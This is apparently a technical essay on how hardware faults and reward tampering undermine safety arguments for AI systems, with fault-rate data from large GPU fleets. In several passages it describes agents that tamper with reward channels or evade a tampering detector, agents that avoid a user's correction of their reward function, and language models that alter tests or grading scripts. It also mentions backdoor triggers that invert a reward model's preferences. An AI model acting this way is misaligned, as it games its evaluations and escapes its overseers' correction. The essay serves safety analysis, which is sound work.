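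The claim that the model will never do Y is much easier to refute, because one exception is enough. If the service handles a billion requests at the same fault rate, about 1,000 of them will involve a fault. If 1% of those faults silently change the answer, ten users will receive answers that the analysis didn't cover. Most of these will probably be harmless or nonsensical, but the analyst cannot rule out Y from the weights alone, because in those ten cases the machine did not compute what the weights specify.

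A claim that a model never produces a certain word often depends on the sampler as well, and the weight file doesn't contain the sampler. Language models usually give every token some probability, however small, so the claim may be true only because the sampler discards the least likely tokens. Anthropic's sampler, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 99% or 99.9%.

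Random faults are also easier to account for than deliberate ones. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, showed that physical faults can remove trained safety behaviour from a language model while its weights on disk stay unchanged. If someone has a reason to cause faults, an average of the model's behaviour over random bit flips is therefore the wrong evidence for the claim that it never does Y.

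### Comparing the remedies

A file hash is the easiest check, and everyone should use one, but it checks only the stored file. An operator can also hash the weights in memory from time to time, which would catch a persistent bit flip. For a quantised model, the operator needs to hash the quantised file and have a way to rebuild it from the original.

Hardware attestation goes further by having special circuitry sign a statement of which program the chip ran and on which inputs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares ways for countries to check each other's use of AI. It suggests that security features built into chips could eventually give the most complete view of what a chip is doing, but also lists unsolved technical problems and the risk that the chip's supplier is untrustworthy. Like cryptographic authentication, attestation identifies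 the program without showing that the chip runs it correctly. Even perfect attestation would only have confirmed that Anthropic's servers were running the program with the compiler bug.

One method that Karvonen and colleagues propose tests the result itself by recomputing it. A second machine reads the first machine's text and calculates which token it would have chosen at each step. Both machines use the same random numbers, so they should nearly always agree, and over 98% of tokens matched in honest set-ups. When they disagree, the second machine measures how far the actual token fell short of its own choice. A shortfall of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, but a shortfall of 5 needs another explanation. The method detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, lower precision in the model's working memory of the conversation.

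The method works well for systematic problems like the compiler bug, which affect many answers. A fault that changes one answer in a billion will go undetected unless someone rechecks that answer. Averaging over many tokens can also hide one large disagreement, so an operator worried about rare faults should look at the largest shortfalls as well as the average. Recomputation usually happens after the user has received the answer, which may be too late if the answer was a command to a machine.

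Karvonen and colleagues detected deviations best when the second machine used the same type of chip and the same software as the first, because rounding differences were then smallest. But two such machines share design mistakes and compiler bugs. I expect an operator would need frequent checks on matching machines to catch small deviations, and occasional checks on a different type of chip to catch errors that the matching machines share. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would need their own trusted computers, and a way to recognise programs and data designed to fool a partial check.

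A provider could in principle supply a mathematical proof of the computation instead, but producing one is very slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* aims to make proofs practical for commercial services, and the statement to be proved allows a small fraction of the computation to fall outside a rounding tolerance. That allowance is reasonable for catching a provider who substitutes a cheaper model, but the proof is much less helpful for showing that something never happens, because a single harmful fault could fall within the allowed fraction.

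Checks that need less computation can run while the model is answering. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and a checksum can test each multiplication. Suppose the inputs are the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the weights are 5 and 6. The results are 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and 4×5 + 6×6 is also 56. If a fault turns 39 into 35, the totals no longer match. But if the weight 6 has already become 7 in memory, both calculations give 62 and the check passes.

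Huang and colleagues estimate that checksums on about 31% of the multiplication work would prevent 80–90% of the accuracy loss from faults. In their tests, generating the first token twice and comparing the copies caught 82% of harmful faults and made users wait about 3% longer for that token. Both methods are worthwhile for ordinary reliability, but they leave too many faults undetected to support a claim that something never happens. Rounding is a further problem because the two totals a checksum compares seldom match exactly, so the check must allow small differences. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which tests checksums on bfloat16 multiplication, reports mostly negative results.

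Finally, an operator can record activations during the run. This tests the actual computation and provides much more information than the output does. Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations into a short fingerprint, which a second machine compares with its own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the sampler, so it would have missed Anthropic's compiler bug. A dishonest provider could also write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and submit a matching fingerprint.

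The recording also relies on the hardware it is meant to test. The comparison can reveal a fault that corrupts an activation before the chip records it, but a fault that strikes later can make the output wrong while the record looks normal. If the operator runs a classifier on the same chip to check the activations for dangerous behaviour, one defect could corrupt both the model and the classifier. Sending the activations to a separate machine removes that shared dependence, though the first chip still has to copy them correctly.

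## Checking arguments that the reward signal cannot be altered

A system that learns by reinforcement acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that receive high rewards. The reward reaches the system through the reward channel, which may include a camera, a scoring program, a network cable and a few bytes of memory. A hardware fault that corrupts the reward can do lasting harm even if the hardware recovers at once, because the system has already learned from the wrong number.

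A developer who says that a learner won't tamper with the reward channel may mean that it can't, or that it would gain nothing by doing so. Both claims depend on the hardware. The first is directly about what the hardware allows, and the designs that support the second work only if the hardware executes the learning algorithm as specified.

### A premise about two bits

Schmidhuber gives an example of a reward axiom for his Gödel machine, the agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The axiom concerns bits 17 and 18 of the machine's memory. If R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between times t₁ and t₂, it reads:

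*If bits 17 and 18 hold "11" at time t₂, then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3.*

Just before stating it, he assumes that these bits can change only through external inputs. A physical circuit satisfies this assumption only if no instruction can write to the two bits, activity in neighbouring memory cells never disturbs them, and no particle flips them. The input wires must also respond to the outside world and not, for instance, to a surge in the machine's own power supply.

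The formula remains true even if a cosmic ray sets both bits to 1, because it defines reward as whatever the memory holds. The total goes up by 3, and a machine that maximises expected total reward counts this 3 like any other, even though the reward no longer has any connection with what people wanted.

More accurate axioms would not solve this problem. If the assumption were replaced with a correct description of the memory chip, including a row-hammer pattern that sets the two bits to 1, the machine could prove that hammering its own memory raises its utility. With the false assumption, it can't prove this. But Schmidhuber allows its initial problem solver to be any traditional reinforcement learning algorithm, which might still find the pattern by trial and error, so the assumption protects people only if the circuit makes it true.

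### Learning when rewards may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked what a learner can achieve when its reward channel is unreliable in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function for that state turns the true reward into the one the learner observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The corruption function for the shower therefore turns every true reward into 1.

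The impossibility result is about regret, which is how much less true reward a learner earns than the best possible policy would. It assumes that any true rewards and any corruption are possible, and shows that every learner's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible learner.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Wherever the true reward is r in the first world, it is 1 − r in the second, and the corruption differs in such a way that the learner observes the same numbers in both. It therefore behaves identically in both. If it earns a true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the first world, so that the most anyone could earn in the mirror world is t − m. The learner's two regrets are

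M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

They add up to M − m whatever the learner does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

If the channel works perfectly in the first world, then in the mirror world it turns every reward r into 1 − r, as a circuit that always inverted the reward would. The learner could not determine which of the two worlds it was in, however much experience it gained through that channel.

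A learner can do better only if something limits the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, such as a laboratory where people have made it virtually certain that the channel works, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. These assumptions are not enough for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it. They consider learners that can find out about one state's reward while in another state, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Such a learner can work out every true reward if it can observe each one from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If q is 2, observations from five states are enough, because at most two can be wrong and at least three will agree on the true reward.

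The safe states and the number q make up a fault model that is reasonable for a sensor that fails in the shower. The model doesn't fit a defect in a circuit that handles every reward, wherever the robot is. Every state is then corrupt, and all five observations may give the same wrong answer.

The paper also considers a learner that picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. If high rewards are plentiful and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step, where the maximum reward is 1. Randomising helps because an ordinary learner seeks out the corrupt states and may spend all its time in that 0.1% of the world. It would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. An engineer who tested the reward channel in randomly chosen states could easily miss the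 problem.

### Isolation as a missing arrow

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to more reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, so this test can only rule incentives out. The test comes from a more general analysis of agent incentives that Everitt and others published in 2021.

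The running example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One stored setting determines whether diamonds add to the reward or subtract from it, and another does the same for rocks. Each setting is either +1 or −1 and changes sign when the agent steps on its tile. An optimal standard learner makes both settings +1 and then collects rocks along with the diamonds. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the setting to the reward.

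To remove the incentive from the machine, an engineer has to ensure that nothing the agent does can change the setting, whether through software, shared memory, heat or the power supply. Erasing the arrow from the action to the setting removes the incentive only from the diagram. Someone drawing the diagram from a memory chip's manual would probably leave out the arrow for row-hammer.

Cosmic rays can change the setting, but they don't create such an incentive. No arrow runs from the agent's actions to the cosmic rays, so they add no path for the agent to use. They may still make the agent learn the wrong thing.

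Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They would rather design agents that gain nothing from tampering.

### Planning with the current reward function

One such design keeps a self-modifying agent from switching to an easier goal by having it judge every future with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine and distinguish two versions of it.

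In one version, the agent expects its future self to follow whatever reward function is in place at that time, so it has a reason to preserve the current one. In the grid, the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks, and a user will correct them if the agent passes by. This agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. In the other version, the agent plans as if it would always follow its current function. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

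The second kind of agent seems better for recovering from hardware faults, because the first kind might resist repair, like the self-modifying agent after a bit flip changed its goal. But the second kind has no reason to protect a correct function from damage, so people need to build that protection around it.

Both versions also assume that the stored reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption covers hardware as well as software, and strictly speaking it is false, because the data stored in a memory chip can slightly affect how much power the chip draws. In most systems this effect is probably too small to matter.

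A more serious assumption in the diagram is that the current reward function is settled before the agent chooses an action, so the choice can't influence it. On a real machine, choosing may take billions of memory accesses, and the function is in memory throughout. If evaluating one plan happened to disturb the function so that this plan scored higher, the planner would select it, even though the algorithm gives the agent no incentive to tamper. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the function in read-only memory, or by scoring the winning plan again on a separate machine.

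The same paper discusses tampering with the information the reward function receives, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which it needs to keep accurate for planning. But the reward function then has to read those beliefs correctly. If an agent is 90% confident that it has arrived, one version of its predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first version would encourage the opposite behaviour when given the second. A fault that swapped the two numbers would have the same effect.

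### Asking about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for agents that learn from a supervisor's approval. The supervisor scores an action by its overall desirability, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest score. But a tampering action can corrupt its own score. In decoupled approval, the agent therefore chooses two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks for a score on the other.

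Suppose an honest action should score 1, and a tampering action should score 0 but adds 10 to whatever number is in the feedback register. An ordinary learner receives 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering. A decoupled learner might carry out each action half the time, independently of which action it requests feedback on. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the feedback for either action, so the honest action averages 1 + 5 = 6 and the tampering action averages 0 + 5 = 5. The honest action still scores 1 higher because tampering inflates both scores equally.

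The general proof uses the same idea. Let k be the action the agent asks about, d its true score, and c the amount that tampering adds. The learning algorithm changes the policy in proportion to

(d + c) × ∇ log π(k),

where π(k) is the probability of choosing k, and the gradient ∇ log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. This gradient averages to zero over the agent's choices of k, because the probabilities must always sum to 1. Since c is independent of k, the term containing c also averages to zero.

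Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback register is two blocks, and the distance between them represents the score. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one. The results below are averages over two training runs.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
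|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, bypassing the register | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the register, so its 6% presumably comes from bumping into the blocks. The agent that faced a penalty learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. An agent trained with a second version of decoupled approval, which used a different learning algorithm, did worse and tampered in 12% of episodes.

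These experiments come closer to a physical reward channel than most, since the agent corrupts the score by moving objects. But the objects are simulated, and the computer running the simulation and the learning algorithm has to work correctly. *REALab* (2020), which introduces the simulator, also acknowledges that the simulator offers few ways to tamper compared with the real world.

The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. That assumption would fail, for example, if a defective circuit gave wrong answers only for certain inputs, as core 59 did, because the error could then depend on the question. The two choices must also be independent, which depends on the random-number generator. If a fault made the two choices always match, the method would become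 ordinary approval learning.

### Three kinds of sign flip

A flipped sign bit turns a reward r into −r rather than adding a fixed amount, and how much this matters depends on the pattern of flips. Suppose a good action has an average true reward of +0.6 and a bad action always has a true reward of −1.

| Fault | Good action appears to earn | Bad action appears to earn | The learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
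| None | +0.6 | −1 | The good action |
| Each reward has a 1% chance of flipping, independently | +0.588 | −0.98 | The good action |
| 90% of the bad action's rewards flip, and no others | +0.6 | +0.8 | The bad action |
| Every reward flips | −0.6 | +1 | The bad action |

If each reward r flips independently with probability p, its average becomes

(1 − p)r + p(−r) = (1 − 2p)r.

If each reward's sign flips with probability p = 0.01, rewards of +1 and −1 shrink to averages of +0.98 and −0.98. Every action's average shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Even a 40% chance of flipping preserves the ranking, although the averages shrink to a fifth and the learner needs roughly 25 times as many observations to tell the actions apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) shows how to correct the averages when the error rates are known. For p = 0.01,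 this would mean dividing each observed reward by 0.98.

Averaging corrects flipped rewards only for events that happen often. If a robot crashes once during training and the penalty flips into a bonus, no other crashes can outweigh the error. At a 1% flip rate, the robot has a 1% chance of learning the wrong lesson from the most important event in its training.

When the flips depend on the action, the bad action's average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8, which is higher than an honest +0.6. This problem can't be detected in advance from the overall fault rate. If the learner tries the bad action only once in a thousand steps while exploring, 0.09% of all rewards flip, less than a tenth of the rate in the harmless case. After the learner starts to prefer the bad action, the rate rises towards 90%.

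Decoupled approval can help if carrying out the bad action flips the sign of the next score. If the agent carries out that action with probability a, and doing so flips the score 90% of the time, then every action's average score is multiplied by 1 − 1.8a. The ranking of actions stays the same as long as a is below about 56%, and learning then makes the bad action rarer. But if the fault occurs only when the circuit processes a score for the bad action, asking about that action separately from carrying it out doesn't help.

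Permanently flipping the reward's sign reverses the whole ranking of actions, so the learner seeks out the worst action it can find. A single bit flip is enough to cause this if the bit stores the sign of a number that multiplies every reward. An engineer counting bit flips would count only one, regardless of how many rewards it reversed.

A permanent flip is also the easiest fault to detect, since one test reward with a known value would reveal it. If rewards flip at random 1% of the time, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one flip. The action-dependent fault is the hardest to find, because tests with the good action would show no errors, however many were run. For a reward channel, how often faults occur matters less than whether they persist and whether they depend on the learner's actions.

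*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a permanent sign flip that OpenAI researchers caused by accident while training a language model. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model close to natural language, so the model wrote fluently while optimizing for negative sentiment, a result the paper calls "maximally bad output".

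The hardware ran that program faithfully, so the error was a bug rather than a hardware fault, but a bit flip in a stored sign could reverse a reward in the same way. Two independent bit flips would rarely reverse both signs. If each had a one in a million chance, both would happen about once in 10¹² cases. But a single coding mistake reversed both signs at once, and hardware faults with a common cause could do the same.

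Many language models now learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers with harmful preferences, all from one subject area, inverted its preferences in seven others. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) warns that someone could hide a trigger in a reward model that inverts its preferences whenever the trigger appears. The first case corresponds to the permanent flip and the second to the input-dependent flip. In both, the reversal is in the network's weights, so perfect hardware would reproduce it.

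Human preference data has a similar problem when people mark the worse of two answers as better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a training method on labels flipped at random. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a flip depend on the pair of answers. Their model is more useful for thinking about hardware defects that only some inputs trigger, although their paper is about labelling mistakes.

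### Reward tampering by language models

Recent work on language models mostly uses the broader term "reward hacking". The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines it as exploiting flaws in the reward function or the task description to earn reward without doing the task, and gives cheating on known test cases as one example.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately uses a flawed grading program. A language model has to produce a 12-digit answer using only the digits 1 and 2, but the program checks only the last two digits. A random answer in the right format has a one in four chance of earning the reward and a one in 4,096 chance of being correct. When the program rewards a wrong answer, the hardware is still executing it exactly as specified.

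*COBALT* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, as a study of how models modify test cases or evaluation scripts. *COBALT* itself gives models incorrect test cases that they can't change, and finds that even the latest models sometimes alter correct programs to satisfy them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models also try to pass a grading script, under instructions that range from encouraging reward hacking to calling it dangerously misaligned.

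All four of these studies concern grading software, so they provide no evidence that a language model has tampered with a reward circuit or could do so. They are still relevant to hardware because training would reinforce an output that reliably caused a hardware fault that raised the score, just as it reinforces an output that fools a grading script.

How likely this is depends on what the model can access. A model that only writes text has little control over how the grading computer uses its memory. A coding agent that runs its own programs on that computer has much more control, and could in principle produce a row-hammer pattern. Running the grader on a separate machine would remove that route and make it harder for the agent to edit the grading script.

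## How often hardware computes wrongly

The examples of the warehouse guard, the proof checker and the language-model service all used invented fault rates. Most real figures come from companies that run tens of thousands of chips at once, but the figures measure different things. Many also leave out errors that nobody noticed, which matter most to a safety argument.

### Failures per billion hours

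Engineers usually express a fault rate in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per 10⁹ device-hours, where a device-hour is one device running for one hour. Suppose 10,000 AI accelerators each have a rate of 100 FIT and run for 1,000 hours. Together they run for 10⁷ device-hours, so the expected number of faults is

10⁷ × 100 / 10⁹ = 1.

If faults occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one fault in a period that averages one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. The invented figure for the guard, a 10⁻⁴ chance of unfaithful execution in a year, is equivalent to about 11 FIT (failures per billion device-hours).

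A FIT rate means little without a definition of failure. A failure could be a flipped bit that the memory corrected, a crash, or a wrong number that reached a user, and these can differ in frequency by a factor of hundreds.

### Defective processors

In 2021, engineers at Google and Facebook reported that some of their processors were silently computing wrong results. Govindaraju and colleagues at Google called the faulty cores "mercurial" and found a few per several thousand machines. Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook and found hundreds of defective processors. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate that large operators now report at one defective processor in 1,000.

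This figure counts faulty processors without measuring how often each one fails, so it is not a failure rate. A processor that gives one wrong answer a year counts the same as one that gives a thousand a day, and Chatzopoulos and colleagues note that there is no public data on how often these processors corrupt a running program. ZenML, which keeps a database of how companies run language models, compares one silent fault per thousand devices today with one per million from cosmic rays in the past. The comparison suggests that defects are now a bigger concern than cosmic rays, but neither number can be converted to a FIT rate because neither is tied to a period of time.

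It is also unclear when the defects arise. Mitra, Govindaraju and Liu (2025) write in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that defective chips get past factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry aims for. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* attributes about 80% of cases to such escapes.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs (graphics processors, which do most AI training) from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Testing before deployment revealed only 25% of the defects. Another 25% surfaced within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the resistance of the circuits.

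The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a defect that only unusual inputs trigger could be present from the start and go undetected for a year. But Zheng and colleagues also found that a GPU's error rate typically rises once errors begin, which fits ageing better. An assessor should therefore not assume that a chip that passed its tests when new is still sound.

### Silent corruption in AI training

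The most useful data on rates also come from ByteDance. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a detector during 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training. To save memory, training software often discards an intermediate result and computes it again later, so the detector can compare the two copies with little overhead. It also runs checksums on matrix multiplications, and it replays suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

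The detector found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs, or about 510 FIT. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident every eight days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* cites a similar estimate from Google of one event every week or two when training its Gemini models. It also cites Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, which works out to roughly 290 FIT.

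These figures agree surprisingly well, given that the companies used different chips and detection methods. They are also far above the 11 FIT assumed for the guard. A GPU at 510 FIT has about a 0.45% chance of an incident in a year, 45 times the chance assumed for the guard. A small guard program would run on a simpler processor and do much less arithmetic, so its real rate might well be lower, but nobody should assume that it is.

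### Errors that the machine reports

Most published reliability data cover logged errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of logs from Delta, a research system with 1,168 recent NVIDIA GPUs. Errors in the links between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours across the system, and 66% of them led to a failed job. In the other 34%, the job finished normally, probably because the link detected the error and resent the data.

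The table converts some of these figures to failures per billion GPU-hours. The last row is a projection for Meta's clusters cited in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). At the projected rate, a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes.

| Event | Approximate FIT per GPU |
|---|---|
| Silent corruption at ByteDance, all 18 incidents | 510 |
| The three of those incidents that visibly disrupted training | 86 |
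| Llama 3 interruptions due to silent corruption | 290 |
| Logged link errors on Delta, averaged over all its GPUs | 120,000 |
| Projected job failures on Meta's clusters | 33,000 |

Reported errors are thus far more common than the silent ones anyone has found. They are expensive, but operators have learned to keep jobs running despite them. For example, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time on useful training. An overall failure rate therefore probably greatly overestimates how often the machine gives wrong results, while the silent error rate is much too low to predict whether a shutdown system will be available.

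### Memory and disks

Cui and colleagues found that GPU memory on Delta ran over 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. They counted only memory errors that flipped at least two bits in the same stored word, because error-correcting codes repair single flips and the system doesn't log them.

Error-correcting codes do not catch every memory error. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of the corruption they studied because these codes protected it. But in 35 million GPU-hours, Lei and colleagues found one case, on one GPU, where a number changed by a single bit between when the program saved it and when it read it back. The codes registered no error, although they are designed to correct single-bit changes.

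Stored files, including a model's weights, can change too. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 2007 study at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, that found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted out of about 97 petabytes written over six months, or roughly one byte in a billion. It also cites a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives that found over 400,000 checksum mismatches. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, and only a later scan of the stored data found them. An operator who relies on a file hash therefore needs to recompute it from time to time.

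### Masking

A raw fault rate overstates the rate of wrong results because many faults never affect the output. The program may not use the faulty circuit, may overwrite the bad value, or may round the difference away. Engineers call this masking. If a chip has 1,000 FIT of faults and 2% of them silently change the output, it has 20 FIT of silent corruption.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, measured masking by simulating a data-centre GPU at the level of its logic gates. They fixed one wire at a time at 0 or 1, as a permanent defect might, and ran 63 small arithmetic programs. For one typical program, the inputs could expose a defect in only 1,507 of the 6,925 places considered. A defect in any of the other 78% would have had no effect while that program was running.

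Across all the programs, about 25,000 simulated runs ended in silent corruption, and about 28,000 ended in a reported error or a hang. So when a defect had an effect, the effect was silent nearly half the time. These proportions apply to short calculations, and a complete application has many later steps in which an error could disappear or cause a crash.

How much masking there is also depends on which output matters. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compared models trained on 15 defective machines with models trained on healthy ones. During pre-training, the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) was nearly identical on all the machines, but the models' weights diverged. In a second experiment, which fine-tuned an existing model on a mathematics test, accuracy stayed within about three percentage points, but models from most of the defective machines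 answered 35–42% of the questions differently from the model trained on a healthy machine.

For comparison, shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 57% of the answers. The faults pushed training towards a different model that was about equally good. This drift in the weights is an error for any argument that a particular training procedure leads to a particular model, but it doesn't matter to someone analysing the finished weights, since the analysis covers whatever weights came out.

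On one machine, a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning left a model that answered no questions correctly on another test. Models on other machines had similar spikes earlier in training and recovered. Xia and colleagues found that the effect of a fault also depends on where it occurs. Faults in the calculations that decide which earlier words a model attends to as it processes text cause lasting deviations in training.

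### Errors cluster in a few machines

Error rates vary so much between machines that a fleet average describes almost none of them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* studied 15 machines that had all failed tests for silent corruption. In one part of the calculation, the worst machine got 2.9% of values wrong, another got fewer than one in ten billion wrong, and several made no errors. Two machines produced about 99.9% of all the wrong values.

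ByteDance's 18 incidents were clustered too. If they had fallen at random on 10,000 GPUs, the chance of any GPU having more than one would have been about 1.5%, but they occurred on only 13 GPUs. Lei and colleagues reproduced every incident on the GPU where it first occurred, though the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. Removing the faulty GPUs cut the rate from about 740 FIT to about 290, with 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second.

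Errors that cluster on a few machines are more likely to repeat than errors spread evenly across a fleet. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is defective and gets one result in 1,000 wrong, so that the fleet's average error rate is one in a million. The chance that a randomly chosen machine gets two results in a row wrong is the chance that it is defective times the chance that a defective machine errs twice, or 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹. This is a thousand times higher than the 10⁻¹² obtained by squaring the average rate.

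A defective part also tends to repeat the same mistakes. Lei and colleagues ran one faulty multiplication 920,000 times and saw only three different wrong answers, which were a number close to zero, infinity, and a large number with the wrong sign. On another GPU, they found errors at regular intervals across a table of results and traced them to a single execution unit. That unit gave correct answers for the same inputs when it used a different circuit.

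Tung and colleagues also saw regular spacing in their simulations. They found that fewer than 40% of the corrupted values with flipped bits had just one flipped bit, and about half of all corrupted values had become zero. Experiments that flip one random bit at a time, like those on language models described earlier, therefore resemble a particle strike more than a defective GPU.

How often a GPU makes errors depends on the inputs as well as the individual machine. One GPU that Zheng and colleagues tested made errors in 32-bit multiplication only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When they replayed the workloads that had first raised an alarm, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100% on some GPUs to one in 100 million on others. A single FIT rate for "the GPU" doesn't show this variation, so an assessor should ask for the spread across machines and the workload used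 to measure the rate.

### Why silent errors are undercounted

SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, calls measuring the rate of silent corruption a contradiction in terms. An operator can count an error only after something reveals it. At ByteDance, three of the 18 incidents visibly disrupted training, so without the detector the company would have recorded only a sixth of them. Meta's count of six interruptions is therefore probably an underestimate of the silent corruption in Llama 3's training.

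Even when a hardware fault causes a visible error, engineers may not trace it to the hardware. Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) describes how engineers at the data-security company spent more than a year investigating a decryption error. The cause was one processor instruction that sometimes gave a wrong answer on one rented cloud machine. The error appeared only because decryption includes a check that the data are intact, which most calculations lack.

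Testing machines directly for defects also misses many defective ones. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's hours-long diagnostic tests on eight machines known to be faulty, and the tests identified two. All eight had passed strict testing before entering service, so they were harder cases than average. Another ByteDance study had found that such tests catch about 70% of faulty machines. Zheng and colleagues report that standard synthetic tests miss over 60% of defective GPUs.

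Different tests find different defects. Meta (2022) reported that short tests running alongside normal work found 70% of its fleet's corruption within 15 days. Longer tests, run while machines are out of service, could take six months to find the same defects, but only they could find the remaining 30%. *ITHICA* (2026) shows how to turn ordinary programs into tests by checking individual instructions. On more than 3,000 servers, these checks found 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the same tests, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026). Each such improvement means that the earlier count was too low.

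Monitoring hardware for errors can make them less frequent. When Zheng and colleagues added software to record intermediate results, two of their defective GPUs made fewer mistakes, probably because the recording changed the timing.

Much of the ByteDance detector's checking compares two calculations on the same GPU, so it too can miss faults, such as a consistent defect like the one in core 59. Lei and colleagues report that every incident they saw was intermittent, but their method is best at finding intermittent faults. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found that some of the defective ones failed on every replay. Periodic replays of whole training jobs and a review of crashes revealed one more faulty GPU, whose fault was in a part of the computation that the detector didn't cover.

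The count can also be too high. The detector once raised an alarm because a bug in the training software had overwritten memory it shouldn't have. But false alarms are easier to correct than missed faults, because an engineer can investigate an alarm.

### What testing can show

Suppose a developer tests a chip for n hours without seeing a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is

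e^(−λn).

The chance that the test finds no errors is 5% when λn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the test would find no errors less than 5% of the time, so engineers call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the rate.

To show a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 1 FIT, the developer needs 3 × 10⁹ device-hours without a failure. On 10,000 devices, that takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 × 10⁹ device-hours, which takes 54 years. If ByteDance had seen no incidents in its 35 million GPU-hours, it could have claimed only that the rate was below about 86 FIT.

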